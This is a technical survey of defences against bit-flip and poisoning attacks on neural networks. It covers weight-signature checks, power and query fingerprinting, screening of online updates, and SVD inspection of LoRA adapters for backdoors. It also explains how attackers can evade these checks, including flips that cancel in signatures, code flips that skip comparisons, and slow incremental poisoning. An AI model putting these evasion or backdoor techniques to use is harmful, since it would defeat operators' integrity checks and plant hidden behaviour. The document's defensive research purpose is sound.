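| ResNet-20 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 514 | 0.1 |
| AlexNet | 8 | 25 | 1 | 257 | 1.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 8 | 2 | 514 | 0.7 |
| ResNet-34 | 37 | 9 | 3 | 771 | 1.8 |
| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 3 | 5 | 1,285 | 0.1 |

Each checked layer needs 256 bytes for its table and one for its hash. The checks took less than 1% of the time the models needed to classify an image on the test board's graphics processor.

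MobileNetV2 was the hardest to protect. It has the most layers, and the attack needed only three flips, so there were few chances for a flip to land in a checked layer. Checking three layers detected 96.2% of attacks. Collisions would cause a miss in at most about 0.4% of cases, so most of the 3.8% of attacks that were missed must have changed only unchecked layers.

Detecting all 50 attacks is good evidence, but a method that misses up to about 6% of attacks could still detect all 50 by luck at least one time in 20. More seriously, the attack made no attempt to avoid the checked layers, even though Javaheripi and Koushanfar assume the attacker knows which layers these are. In ResNet-20, checking eight layers was enough to catch every individual flip, so the attack never touched the other 12. The experiments don't show how many more flips an attacker would need to do the same damage using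 only those 12 layers.

Another weakness of the sensitivity score is that, like a contribution score, it is zero for any weight of zero, however much damage a flip there could do. In a separate study of the same attack on ResNet-20, 844 of 1,000 flips hit weights between −32 and 32, on a scale from −128 to 127. HASHTAG still seems to choose useful layers, perhaps because it only needs to rank layers correctly, not individual weights.

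Backdoors could be harder for HASHTAG to catch because it chooses layers by their effect on ordinary loss, and backdoors leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. *ObfusBFA* (Yan, Qiu and Zhang, 2025), a paper on another bit-flip defence, reports that the TBT backdoor attack targets neurons in the final layer. A defender worried about backdoors should check that layer regardless of its score.

### RADAR

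Li, Rakin and colleagues (2021), in *RADAR*, check every layer but use much shorter signatures. They divide the weights into groups, add up the weights in each group to get a sum *M*, and keep two bits:

*S*_A = ⌊*M*/256⌋ mod 2

*S*_B = ⌊*M*/128⌋ mod 2.

The brackets mean rounding down, and "mod 2" means the remainder after dividing by two. The program checks each chunk of weights as the processor fetches it from main memory, which leaves an attacker little time to change the weights between the check and their use.

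The signature is designed to catch flips of the top bit. In 100 attacks with ten flips each, all 1,000 flips in ResNet-20 and 913 of those in ResNet-18 hit that bit. Flipping it changes the sum by 128, so a single flip always changes *S*_B. Two flips in the same direction change the sum by 256, which leaves *S*_B the same but changes *S*_A.

Two flips in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose a group contains the weights 5 and −7, which add up to −2. Flipping their top bits turns them into −123 and 121, which also add up to −2, so the signature stays the same even though both weights are badly wrong.

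RADAR deals with this in two ways. One is a secret 16-bit key that determines which weights to negate before adding them. If the key negates the second weight in the example, the sum is 5 + 7 = 12 before the attack and −123 − 121 = −244 after it. *S*_A changes from 0 to 1, which raises an alarm. However, two flips in the same direction now cancel if the key negates only one of the weights. With a random key, any two top-bit flips in the same group still have about a 50% chance of cancelling, but the attacker can no longer pick a pair that is certain to cancel.

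The other measure is interleaving, which builds each group from weights that are far apart in the layer. Flips close together then usually fall into different groups, where each one changes *S*_B. The spacing can also be secret.

With interleaving and groups of 512 weights, RADAR detected an average of 9.6 out of 10 flips in ResNet-18. One mismatch is enough to raise an alarm, so RADAR should detect a larger share of attacks than of individual flips. Li and colleagues also simulated a million attacks on a layer of 512 weights, each with ten random top-bit flips. The miss rate was one in 100,000 with groups of 32 and one in a million with groups of 16.

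They then gave the attacker ten extra flips, chosen to cancel the original ten. Detection in ResNet-20 fell sharply without interleaving, but with interleaving it stayed close to its level against the ordinary attack. An attacker can also flip the second-highest bit instead of the top one, but this took about 30 flips to do the same damage as ten top-bit flips. Adding a third bit to the signature detects these flips as well.

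When a signature doesn't match, RADAR sets every weight in the group to zero. This works fairly well because most weights are already close to zero, and a few very large altered weights cause most of the damage. Ten bit flips reduced ResNet-18's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%. Zeroing the affected groups brought it back to 66.33% with groups of 128 weights and 60.69% with groups of 512. ResNet-20's accuracy fell from 90.15% to 18.01% and recovered to 81.07% with groups of 8, but only to 61.32% with groups of 32. With smaller groups, RADAR zeroes fewer unaltered weights but needs more signatures. The paper's abstract reports a recovery to above 69% for ResNet-18, which is higher than either ResNet-18 result given here.

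For ResNet-18 with groups of 512 weights, the signatures take up 5.6 kilobytes, and the checks added 1.83% to the running time on a simulated processor. For ResNet-20 with groups of 8, the figures were 8.2 kilobytes and 5.27%. The abstract's figure of under 1% applies only to ResNet-18 without interleaving. A standard error-detecting code would have added 0.317 seconds per image for ResNet-18, compared with RADAR's 0.060, and needed 36.4 kilobytes.

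Javaheripi and Koushanfar report that HASHTAG is 175 to 183 times faster than RADAR, but the comparison is misleading because they express each method's time as a share of the model's own running time. For ResNet-20, that running time was 66.3 milliseconds in RADAR's simulation and 661.8 milliseconds on HASHTAG's processor. In milliseconds, HASHTAG was only about 18 times faster on that network. It also checked eight layers while RADAR checked all 20, and the two ran on different hardware.

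### Encoding only sensitive weights

An earlier method, described in *Concurrent weight encoding-based detection for bit-flip attack on neural network accelerators* (Liu, Wen and Wang, 2020), checks individual weights, encoding only those where a bit flip would do the most harm. It relies on the attack's tendency to concentrate its flips. According to Javaheripi and Koushanfar, the method finds these weights by the size of their gradients and trains a classifier to recognise tampering in them.

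Javaheripi and Koushanfar compared HASHTAG with the best results published for this method. On ResNet-20, the method detected 96% of attacks, with a false-positive rate of 12% and 47 kilobytes of storage. It detected every attack on the other two networks, with a false-positive rate of 4% and 302 kilobytes of storage on ResNet-34, and 6% and 26 kilobytes on MobileNetV2. HASHTAG detected every attack on all three networks, with no false positives and at most 1.3 kilobytes of storage. The comparison doesn't include running times for the earlier method.

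The gap in false positives may be partly due to different aims. Liu and colleagues wanted to distinguish attacks from random memory errors, which rarely affect accuracy, while HASHTAG flags any change in a checked layer. HASHTAG's approach is usually better for a model that should never change, because reloading the weights fixes the problem whether an attack or a random error caused it.

### Attacks on the checking code

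A signature check is only useful if the code that compares the signatures works correctly. When a compiler has turned the network into a standalone program, Rowhammer can flip bits in the program's code as well as in its weights. Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2025) show in *BITSHIELD* that an attacker can use such flips to break the check. In one example, a single flip turns an instruction that copies a value into instructions that end the current function, so any signature comparison later in that function never runs. On average, 2.88% of the code bits in the 13 programs they examined could each reduce the model to random guessing when flipped alone.

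BITSHIELD looks for signs of tampering in how the network reaches each answer. It takes the network's output probabilities and measures how far they are from giving every class the same probability. It then calculates the gradient of this distance with respect to the last layer's weights and adds up the absolute values to get a single number, *g*. Before deployment, the defender records the minimum, mean and maximum of *g* on the training data. The normal range runs from

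*g*_min − *e*(*g*_mean − *g*_min) to *g*_max + *e*(*g*_max − *g*_mean),

where *e* is a safety margin, set to 0.3 in the main tests. If *g* ranged from 2 to 10 on the training data with a mean of 5, any input with a value below 1.1 or above 11.5 would raise an alarm.

The compiler protects this check by using a checksum of the correct code to scramble some of the numbers the check needs. While the model runs, the program computes the checksum of the code in memory and uses it to unscramble the numbers. If an attacker has changed the code, the numbers come out wrong and *g* is likely to fall outside the normal range. The program also compares checksums before each layer and deliberately crashes if they don't match.

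Chen and colleagues simulated attackers who knew how the defence worked and tried to evade it. They report that BITSHIELD mitigated 97.51% of attacks, including all attacks on code and 92.52% of those on weights, and slowed the models by an average of 2.47%. The mitigated attacks include some that never triggered an alarm. Of 5,000 attacks on code, the checks caught 2,511. In nearly all the others, the attacker couldn't find suitable bits to flip. Of 2,500 attacks on weights, the check on *g* caught 2,225 (89%), and 187 succeeded. When the attacker could avoid up to 90% of the bits that most affected *g*, the success rate rose to 15.29%.

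With the margin at 0.3, the two models tested for false alarms had none on ordinary test images, and at most 1.32% of images from unrelated datasets triggered one.

If only the weights need checking, a signature may still be the better choice. In the same paper's comparison, NeuroPots, which combines decoy neurons with signatures, stopped every attack on weights, although it slowed the models more than BITSHIELD did and lowered their accuracy by 1.38 percentage points. BITSHIELD's check also depends on the input, so it might miss a backdoor until the trigger appears. The evaluation did not include backdoors.

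Yan and colleagues argue that BITSHIELD doesn't work on models with low-precision integer weights because it needs gradients that such models cannot provide. Chen and colleagues, who developed BITSHIELD, tested it only on full-precision models, so their results don't show whether the objection is correct.

Yan and colleagues developed ObfusBFA, which adds random dummy operations that move the vulnerable bits to unpredictable places in memory, so a planned attack flips more or less random bits. Most of these flips are harmless. When the team reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in a widely used mathematics library, only 85 of the changes lowered the model's accuracy and another 148 caused crashes or timeouts. ObfusBFA doesn't alert the operator to an attack, so it would work best alongside a signature check.

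### Applying signatures to large language models

The signature methods above were developed on image classifiers, which are much smaller than modern language models. With RADAR's groups of 512, a model with 70 billion weights would need about 34 megabytes of signatures, about 6,000 times as much as ResNet-18 needs. That may be too much to fit in a chip's protected memory.

HASHTAG's signatures would remain very small, but computing them could be slow because the Pearson hash must process a layer's weights one after another. At a billion 8-bit weights per second, a layer with 800 million weights would take 0.8 seconds, which is too long to repeat for every word the model generates. Splitting the layer into blocks and hashing them in parallel would be faster but require more signatures. Many language models also store their weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers, so RADAR's signature, which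 relies on the top bit of an 8-bit integer, would need a new design.

### Checking a model by its power use

Some suppliers license models in a sealed form that prevents users from reading the weights. *Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) checks such models on small processors by measuring the processor's power use, which changes slightly when the weights change.

The user first runs the clean model 500 times on the same input, recording the power each time. A filter keeps only the narrow frequency band that carries most of the signal from the computation. One recording becomes the template, and the correlations of the other 499 with it show how much clean runs normally vary. To check the model later, the user records five more runs on the same input and correlates them with the template. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of values, then estimates how likely the difference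 between the new correlations and the original 499 would be if the model had not changed. The method raises an alarm if this probability is below one in 100,000.

Paul and Zuzak tried this on four small models, three for images and one for spoken keywords. They tampered with the models in three ways: retraining the whole model to add a backdoor, retraining only the final layer on wrong labels, and changing four weights in the final layer by flipping bits. The method correctly classified all 1,200 tampered cases and all 400 clean ones using only the power drawn by the final layer. As with activations, a change in an earlier layer can affect the power drawn by later layers. In a small digit classifier, they detected each of 100 single-bit changes to the second convolutional layer from the power use of any later layer.

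The results were much worse with three recordings than with five. The method detected 9% to 27% of the bit-flip cases, depending on the model, and raised false alarms on 26% to 77% of the clean ones. Paul and Zuzak explain that the statistical test needs at least five recordings. But a test with a threshold of one in 100,000 should almost never flag a clean model, however few recordings it uses, so the stated probabilities are questionable.

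The method also needs a new template for each device, and changes in temperature or a failing component can trigger an alarm. Customers of a cloud service can't use it unless the provider gives them detailed power measurements.

### Checking a model with test queries

Those customers can still send the model queries and check its answers. He, Zhang and Lee (2019), in *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, create test inputs, called sensitive samples, whose outputs change as much as possible when the weights change. They measure an input's sensitivity by adding up the squared gradients of the outputs with respect to the weights:

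*S*(*x*) = ‖∂*f*(*W*, *x*)/∂*W*‖².

They start from an ordinary image and adjust its pixels step by step to increase this value, keeping the changes small so that the provider can't easily recognise the image as a test.

One sample may not be enough to detect every change to the weights. Suppose a model's output is *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂, so that an input's sensitivity is *x*₁² + *x*₂². The inputs (3, 4) and (5, 0) both score 25, but changing *w*₂ doesn't affect the output for (5, 0). In a larger network, inactive neurons hide changes in the same way. He and colleagues therefore choose samples one at a time, each time adding the one that activates the most neurons not yet covered.

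The customer needs the original model to create the samples and record the correct answers, but only needs to send queries to run the test. In tests by He and colleagues on backdoored, poisoned and compressed models, the method detected more than 99.95% of the changes with fewer than ten samples when the model returned only its top answer, and needed fewer than three when the model returned more information. It raised no false alarms. Avoiding them requires the provider's hardware to give the same answers as the customer's, which is easier to ensure for a top answer than for exact probabilities.

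A signature detects nearly any change to the weights it covers, including changes that a test query would miss because they do not affect the model's answer. But the answer to a query depends on every layer and on the code that runs the model, so a query can expose some attacks that leave the weights untouched. A provider who recognises the test inputs could still evade this check by answering them with a clean copy of the model.

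## Deciding whether an online update is poisoned

When a model keeps learning, its signature changes even without an attack, so the defender has to judge whether clean data could plausibly have produced the observed change in the weights.

Honest and poisoned updates can change a model in similar ways. An honest update can be large because the new data are unusual, and a poisoned one can be small because most of its training examples are clean. In *When the World Lies* (2026), a paper on backdoors in models that predict how an environment will develop, three of four poisoned models fell within the range of the clean ones on every diagnostic. *SilentCall* (2026) reports that honest changes to language models grow with the number of training steps. A fair comparison therefore uses updates with a similar number of steps.

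### From checkpoint to decision

The defender first saves a checkpoint, a copy of the current weights and everything else needed to resume training. The defender then trains on the new data to produce a candidate model. The candidate should not serve users yet, unlike the model in the automatic fine-tuning example from Zhang and colleagues.

Next, the monitor compares the candidate with the checkpoint in the watched layers and turns the difference into a score. If the score is low, the operator accepts the candidate. If it is high, the operator rolls back, discarding the candidate and returning to the checkpoint. For scores in between, the operator can hold the candidate while someone inspects the new data or runs slower tests. The three methods below use a single threshold, so they have no holding step.

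Rolling back an update restores only the weights. If the poisoned examples stay in the training store, the next update will learn from them again, so the operator also has to set aside the data used in the rejected update. Rolling back also removes what the model learned from honest examples in the same batch, so a false alarm discards useful learning.

### How MIST models clean change

*Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, 2026) introduces MIST (Model Incremental Spectra Tracking), which simulates clean updates in advance and flags any real update that doesn't resemble them. MIST monitors only one layer, so the paper's experiments directly test whether watching part of a network is enough to detect poisoned updates.

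MIST needs a lot of trusted data. The defender must have trained the first version of the model on clean data and must still have that data and a clean test set. Pasini and colleagues also assume that the defender can vet only a small part of each new batch. The new data should come from the same distribution as the old, which rules out updates made because conditions have changed, a common reason for updating a model.

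MIST reads pre-activations, the sums that a layer computes before applying its non-linear function. Unlike activations, they reveal changes that ReLU would hide. For each class, MIST takes the test images that the model assigns to that class, records their pre-activations in the last convolutional layer, and rescales the values to between −1 and 1. It then divides this range into bins and calculates the share of values in each. This histogram is the spectrum for that class.

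The change in a spectrum is the straight-line distance between the old and new histograms. Suppose the shares in four bins change from 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. Each share has moved by 0.1, so the distance is √(4 × 0.1²) = 0.2.

A histogram shows how many values fall in each range but not which neurons produced them, so it stays the same if two neurons swap values. Pasini and colleagues chose it because the activations of single neurons vary widely between training runs, even on the same data, while the overall distribution is steadier. An online update starts from the existing weights, so its neurons probably keep their roles better than they would in a network trained from scratch, and some of the detail the histogram discards might have been useful.

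To measure how much a clean update changes a network, the defender trains a new network on a random half of the trusted training set and fine-tunes it on the other half. Comparing the spectra before and after fine-tuning gives one distance per class. Pasini and colleagues repeated this 15 times, which gives a table of 15 rows and ten columns for a ten-class problem. Training 15 extra networks is practical for small image classifiers but not for large language models, where defenders can compare the weights instead.

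When a real update arrives, MIST calculates the same distances between the candidate and its predecessor. Write *x* for this list of distances, *μ* for the average row of the table and Σ for the covariance matrix, which describes how much the distances vary and how far they rise and fall together. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance:

*D*² = (*x* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*).

An example with two classes shows why the covariance matters. Suppose the distance for each class averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two distances have a correlation of 0.8. An update with distances of 1.2 and 1.2 scores 4.4, while one with distances of 1.2 and 0.8 scores 40. Each distance is equally far from its average in both updates, but the second scores higher because the two distances rarely move in opposite directions.

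MIST raises an alarm if *D*² exceeds the 99.9th percentile of the chi-squared distribution, which is 13.8 for two classes and 29.6 for ten. If the distances of clean updates followed a normal distribution with a known mean and covariance, their scores would follow this chi-squared distribution, and one clean update in 1,000 would cause a false alarm.

That figure is optimistic when the defender has only 15 simulated updates. One of the test datasets has 43 classes, so its covariance matrix contains 43 variances and 903 covariances. MIST uses standard Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage to keep the calculation stable, but this can't make up for having so few updates. The score also rises when the distances are unusually small, so a very small clean update could trigger an alarm.

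### How well MIST detected poisoned updates

Pasini and colleagues tested MIST on ResNet-18 using small colour photographs, house numbers, German traffic signs and celebrity faces. For each kind of image, they made ten clean updates, plus ten poisoned updates with each of eight backdoor attacks. Some triggers were visible patches, and others were faint reflections, wave patterns or slight distortions of the whole image.

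They then repeated the test with an extra clean update before the one being examined, to see whether ordinary learning would make MIST less reliable.

| Images | Poisoned updates detected | False alarms | Detected after an extra clean update | False alarms after an extra clean update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 77 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 76 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| House numbers | 72 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 77 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
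| Traffic signs | 80 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 80 of 80 | 2 of 10 |
| Faces | 57 of 80 | 0 of 10 | 64 of 80 | 1 of 10 |
| Total | 286 of 320 | 0 of 40 | 297 of 320 | 6 of 40 |

The published table's column headings for the second test appear to be in the wrong order, so the counts in the last two columns here follow the order that fits the accuracies reported alongside them.

Pasini and colleagues report 95% accuracy on the first test, the average of an 89% detection rate and 100% accuracy on clean updates. MIST did worst on faces, where it missed five of the ten poisoned updates made with the attack that slightly warps the image. The result on clean updates is also uncertain, because a method with a true false-positive rate of 7% would have about a one in 20 chance of raising no false alarms on 40 clean updates.

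Three other detectors were less accurate than MIST on average, with Neural Cleanse at 64%, ABS at 73% and FeatuRE at 75%. Neural Cleanse searches for a small change to the input that makes the model return a particular label, and it wrongly flagged seven of the ten clean traffic-sign models. ABS stimulates neurons artificially, while FeatuRE looks for triggers in the network's internal features. MIST had the highest accuracy, or tied for the highest, in 31 of the 32 combinations of attack and dataset. However, the other three examine a finished model without a trusted earlier version, so much of MIST's advantage may come from having one.

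The extra clean update left the detection rate roughly the same, at 93%, but raised the false-positive rate from 0 to 15%. At that rate, a team that updates its model weekly would get about eight false alarms a year. Pasini and colleagues attribute these alarms to the model's growing distance from the original reference and suggest simulating clean updates again when more trusted data become available. They tested only one extra update and acknowledge that what would happen after 20 or 50 is an open question. They also ran the attacks with standard settings, so no attack was designed to keep the spectra within their normal range.

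In preliminary experiments, reading additional layers consistently made detection worse. Pasini and colleagues suggest that those layers added more noise than information, but they give no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear, as is whether combining the layers differently would have avoided it.

### A threshold from one clean task

A defender without the original training data can still try to detect poisoning. In *Addressing the Devastating Effects of Single-Task Data Poisoning in Exemplar-Free Continual Learning*, Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues (2025) studied image classifiers that learn a series of tasks, each with new classes, without keeping images from earlier tasks. The attacker controls the data for one task and knows nothing about the model or the other tasks.

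Even this limited attacker can lower accuracy on classes whose training images it did not alter. In one test, a network learned ten classes of photograph in tasks of two classes each. Blurring the training images of one class lowered the final accuracy across all ten from 60.5% to 46.0%. Accuracy on classes learned after the attack fell from 63.9% to 50.2%, although their training images were clean. When a network learned all ten classes together, the same attack barely affected the classes outside the poisoned task.

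A routine accuracy test may not reveal the attack, because the defender has no clean test data. The validation images come from the same batch as the training images, so they are blurred too, and the network does reasonably well on them.

Pawlak and colleagues therefore measure how far the network's activations move during training. Their published algorithm runs the task's images through the model before and after training, finds the average activations in each layer, measures how far these averages have moved, and sums the movements from the first layer to the last. They call the method task-vector detection, after earlier work in which a task vector is the difference between a model's weights, not its activations, before and after learning a task.

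Pawlak and colleagues plot a running total of the changes in the layers' averages, draw a straight line from the first total to the last, and use the line's angle as the score. Suppose a clean task moves the averages in four layers by 1, 2, 2 and 2, while a poisoned task moves them by 1, 3, 4 and 5. The running totals are 1, 3, 5 and 7 for the clean task and 1, 4, 8 and 13 for the poisoned one. With one unit between layers on the graph, the line rises at 63° for the clean task and 76° for the poisoned one.

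To set the threshold, the defender trains on one early task assumed to be clean several times with different random seeds, and uses the largest resulting angle. The system saves a checkpoint before each later task. If the angle after training is above the threshold, the system restores the checkpoint and moves on to the next task.

Pawlak and colleagues tested the method on a ResNet-32 that learned photographs in groups of ten classes. They describe the test set as 92% clean, but their percentages match 45 clean tasks and 20 poisoned ones for each attack. With the largest clean angle as the threshold, the method detected 16 of the 20 attacks that blurred every class in the task and 12 of the 20 that blurred only half of them, with one false alarm. Lowering the threshold to the 90th percentile of the clean angles raised these counts to 17 and 14 without adding false alarms. The method missed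 more of the attacks that blurred half the classes, and those attacks also did more harm to later tasks.

The gap between clean and poisoned tasks grew as Pawlak and colleagues included more layers. In the example above, it grows from 0 to 1, 3 and 6. A running total produces this pattern whenever poisoning moves each additional layer more than clean training does. But random differences between clean tasks also add up across layers, so including more layers helps detection only if the gap grows faster than those differences. Pawlak and colleagues don't report detection rates for different numbers of layers, so their finding doesn't contradict MIST's worse results with more layers.

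The method needs little trusted data, but it depends on the choice of clean task. If that task is poisoned, its large angles set a high threshold that later attacks can easily stay under. An unpoisoned task with very different images could also move the activations enough to trigger a false alarm. The experiments didn't include backdoors.

### Scoring two updates together

Rejecting an update is easy to undo, but an undetected poisoned update affects the updates that follow. If a poisoned task has already shifted the model in the wrong direction, the next clean task may cause a large change by correcting it. Hu and Duan (2026), in *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, point out that this correction can't be distinguished from a new attack by the size of one update. They propose a score that uses the last two updates.

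Their method applies to a kind of continual learning that discourages large changes. Each new set of weights minimises

*L*ₜ(*w*) + ½‖*w* − *w*ₜ₋₁‖²_*H*,

where *L*ₜ is the error on the new data, *w*ₜ₋₁ is the previous set of weights and *H* determines how strongly the penalty resists changes to each weight. The model therefore moves only part of the way toward the weights that would suit the new task best.

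Consider a model with a single weight that moves halfway at each update. The clean data favour a value of 10, and one poisoned task favours 30:

| Task | Weight after update | Change | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 0 | – |
| Poisoned | 20 | +10 | 20 |
| Clean | 15 | −5 | 20 |
| Clean | 12.5 | −2.5 | 0 |

In this example, the score is the size of twice the latest change minus the previous one. The last update still moves the weight by 2.5 as the model recovers, but the score falls to 0 because the last two tasks favour the same value. In general, Hu and Duan calculate

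*d*ₜ = ‖*D*¹(*w*ₜ − *w*ₜ₋₁) − *D*²(*w*ₜ₋₁ − *w*ₜ₋₂)‖.

The matrices *D*¹ and *D*² are chosen to cancel the effect of the older weights *w*ₜ₋₂. Calculating them requires the strength of the penalty and the curvature of the error, which is how quickly the error's gradient changes as the weights change.

The score can't show which of the two tasks was poisoned. In the example, it is 20 both when the poisoned task arrives and when the clean one follows. So when the score is well above the average of recent scores, Hu and Duan's algorithm raises an alarm, discards both updates and returns to *w*ₜ₋₂. The experiments set the limit at 2.5 times the average of the previous five scores and rolled back only the latest update, so they don't measure what is lost by discarding both.

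For a linear model, Hu and Duan also prove a limit on the final error. They assume that the same true relationship holds in every task, that the tasks together contain enough information to learn it, and that the attacker changes only the training labels. They replace the recent average with a threshold calculated from the model and the amount of noise in the labels. If the attacker poisons *K* of *T* tasks, the final error is at most proportional to *K*²/*T*. If *K* stays fixed, the error shrinks toward zero as the model learns more tasks, however large each attack is.

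The tests used two image classifiers, each trained on 100 batches of 500 images, with ten of those batches poisoned by the attacker. One classifier kept a pretrained network frozen and trained only a final layer on the 768 numbers it produced for each image. The attacker added 10 to each of these numbers. Because this attack changes the inputs instead of the labels, the theorem does not cover it. The other classifier was a small convolutional network trained from scratch. The method detected all the attacks on both classifiers, and the frozen-network classifier's accuracy stayed close to that of a model that was never attacked.

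Adding 10 to every input feature is a crude attack, so we can't infer much from the result about backdoors carefully designed to cause small changes. Hu and Duan plot the detected attacks but don't report a false-positive rate.

The full calculation also needs too much memory for most networks. With *p* trainable weights, it stores 3*p*² + 2*p* numbers, which is about 17.7 billion for the 76,800 weights in the final layer of the partly frozen classifier. Keeping only one curvature value per weight reduces the storage to a small multiple of *p*. Hu and Duan used this shortcut for the small convolutional network.

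The defender could also save work with the partly frozen classifier. Its pretrained network should never change, so the defender can check that part with signatures and judge only the final layer statistically.

### Poisoning in small steps

All three methods look for an update that stands out. An attacker who can contribute to many updates can avoid standing out by poisoning each one slightly. The false ratings in the travel-assistant example work this way, and *AI Integrity* (2026) warns of the same tactic.

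Suppose a defender watches one layer and measures the length of its weight difference at each update. This is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to its weights. Five clean updates have lengths of 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.2 and 0.8. Their mean is 1.0, and their sample standard deviation is

√[(0² + 0.1² + 0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) / 4] ≈ 0.16.

A new update with a length of 1.6 is about 3.8 standard deviations above the mean. This is suspicious, but it is weaker evidence than 3.8 standard deviations would usually be, because only five updates were used to estimate the variation. If clean lengths follow a normal distribution, about one clean update in 80 would be at least this many standard deviations above the mean of five earlier ones.

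Suppose the attacker makes ten updates of length 1.2. Each is only about 1.3 standard deviations above the mean, so all ten pass. If they all point in the same direction, they move the layer a total distance of 12.

Ten honest updates with a length of 1.0 would usually move the layer much less. If their directions are unrelated (at right angles to one another), the layer ends up √10, or about 3.2, from where it started. Comparing each version with the one before it reveals almost nothing about this attack, but comparing the latest version with the original shows that the layer has moved nearly four times as far as expected.

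An attacker can more subtly add a small push to each honest update. If each honest change has a length of 1.0 and the attacker adds 0.3 in a fixed direction at right angles to it, the update's length is only 1.04. After ten updates, the layer is 4.4 from the original instead of 3.2, a difference that may be too small to notice. After 100, it is 31.6 away instead of 10. The gap widens because the attacker's part grows in proportion to the number of updates, while the honest part grows only with its square root.

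A threshold based on recent scores can make the problem worse because poisoned updates raise the threshold too. With Hu and Duan's limit of 2.5 times the average of the last five scores, an attacker could increase the score by 20% at every update without triggering an alarm. Each new score would be only about 1.7 times the recent average, but after 20 updates the score would be 38 times its original value.

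A theoretical result supports keeping a longer record. *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization* (2020) studies distributed training, in which many machines calculate changes to a shared model and some of them are malicious. It proves that malicious changes small enough to fall within each round's normal variation can still add up to a lasting error. A method that doesn't track each machine from one round to the next can't prevent this in general. The equivalent for online updates would be to keep a running total for each data source as well as for the model. This works only if an attacker can't keep switching identities.

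*Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) reaches a similar result for a method that compares several models trained in parallel. If the attacker pushes in the same direction for *T* rounds, the expected sum of squared differences between the models rises in proportion to *T*. But the paper also shows that poisoning doesn't always increase the differences, because attackers who coordinate can submit unusually uniform updates that partly offset the effect of their push.

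More history doesn't help detect a poisoned update if the attacker has poisoned all of that history. Hu and Duan prove that the kind of learning they study can't be guaranteed to reach the right answer when an attacker shifts a fixed share of all tasks. In their simplest case, the true value is *w** and the attacker adds the same amount, Δ, to every label. A model that keeps learning ends up at *w** + Δ, while one that resists the new data never corrects its initial error. The poisoned data are identical to honest data with a true value of *w** + Δ. A trusted model or test set from before the attack could reveal the difference because it doesn't depend on the poisoned data.

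A defender should therefore keep the original reference model as well as the previous version. The previous version helps identify a single bad update, and the original reveals changes built up over many. The comparison with the original requires only the weights of the watched layers, so the extra storage can be small. Rolling back still requires complete checkpoints, and the operator may have to go back many versions, since an alarm about total distance doesn't show which updates were responsible.

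Legitimate updates can also keep moving a model in one direction, for example when a product's users gradually change, so a large distance from the original doesn't prove poisoning. When a cumulative alarm sounds, it is therefore better to hold the update and test the model on trusted data than to roll back automatically. Legitimate updates may eventually take the model so far from the original that the alarm sounds all the time, and the defender will need a newer reference. Switching resets the measured distance to zero, so the monitor will treat any poisoning already in the new reference as normal.

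## Inspecting the weight changes in an updated language model

Simulating clean updates, as MIST does, takes too much compute for a large language model, so the defender can instead examine the difference between the weights before and after the update. Some methods look in this difference for a pattern typical of backdoors, and others try to recover the trigger or the hidden behaviour from it.

### Fine-tuning and low-rank adapters

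Developers usually update a language model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on a smaller set of new examples. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so the difference between the old and new weights has as many values as the model has weights.

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on called an adapter. For a 4,096 × 4,096 weight matrix *W*, the adapter consists of a 4,096 × *r* matrix *B* and an *r* × 4,096 matrix *A*, where *r* is the rank. The model then uses *W* + *BA* in place of *W*. When *r* is 16, *A* and *B* together contain 131,072 numbers, compared with 16.8 million in *W*.

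The product *BA* is the weight difference, so anyone with the adapter file can calculate it without the original model. This is useful because people share adapters on public sites such as Hugging Face, where an attacker can upload a backdoored one. An operator who updates a model through adapters can also inspect each one before deploying it.

### The singular value decomposition

A weight difference Δ*W* turns an input vector into a change in the output. The singular value decomposition splits it into separate parts:

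Δ*W* = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each part responds to one input direction *v* and produces one output direction *u*. The singular value σ is the strength of that response. The input directions are at right angles to one another, as are the output directions. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest.

Suppose a 2×2 weight difference has the rows (3, 1) and (−1, −3). Multiplying it by the input (1, 1) gives (4, −4), which is 4 times (1, −1). Multiplying it by (1, −1) gives (2, 2), which is 2 times (1, 1). The singular values are therefore 4 and 2. If (1, 1) represented a trigger word and (1, −1) the attacker's reply, the strongest part of this update would link the two.

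The singular values also summarise the update. Its total size is √(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.47, the same as the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes. The largest singular value makes up 4/6, or 67%, of their sum, a share known as the concentration. An update with singular values of 4.4 and 0.8 has the same total size but a concentration of 85%. Spectral entropy measures how evenly the values are spread:

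*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is each singular value's share of the sum. It is 0.64 for the first update and 0.43 for the second. A backdoor that links one trigger to one reply might produce a more concentrated update than training on varied examples would.

The singular values of an adapter's weight change *BA* are quick to compute. QR factorisation gives *B* = *Q*_B*R*_B and *A*ᵀ = *Q*_A*R*_A, and the matrix *R*_B*R*_Aᵀ has the same non-zero singular values as *BA*. For a rank-16 adapter, this matrix is only 16 × 16.

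### Which matrices to read

A language model passes a vector for each token through its layers, and each layer reads this vector and adds to it. In the attention part of a layer, the query and key matrices determine which earlier tokens matter, the value matrix extracts information from them, and the output matrix writes the result to the vector. The rest of the layer has its own matrices that read the vector and a down projection matrix that writes to it.

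A model with a backdoor must detect the trigger and then produce the behaviour. The trigger should therefore leave traces in the matrices that read from the residual stream, and the behaviour in those that write to it. Methods that use only summary statistics usually examine the attention matrices, which many adapters change.

### Screening adapters by their singular values

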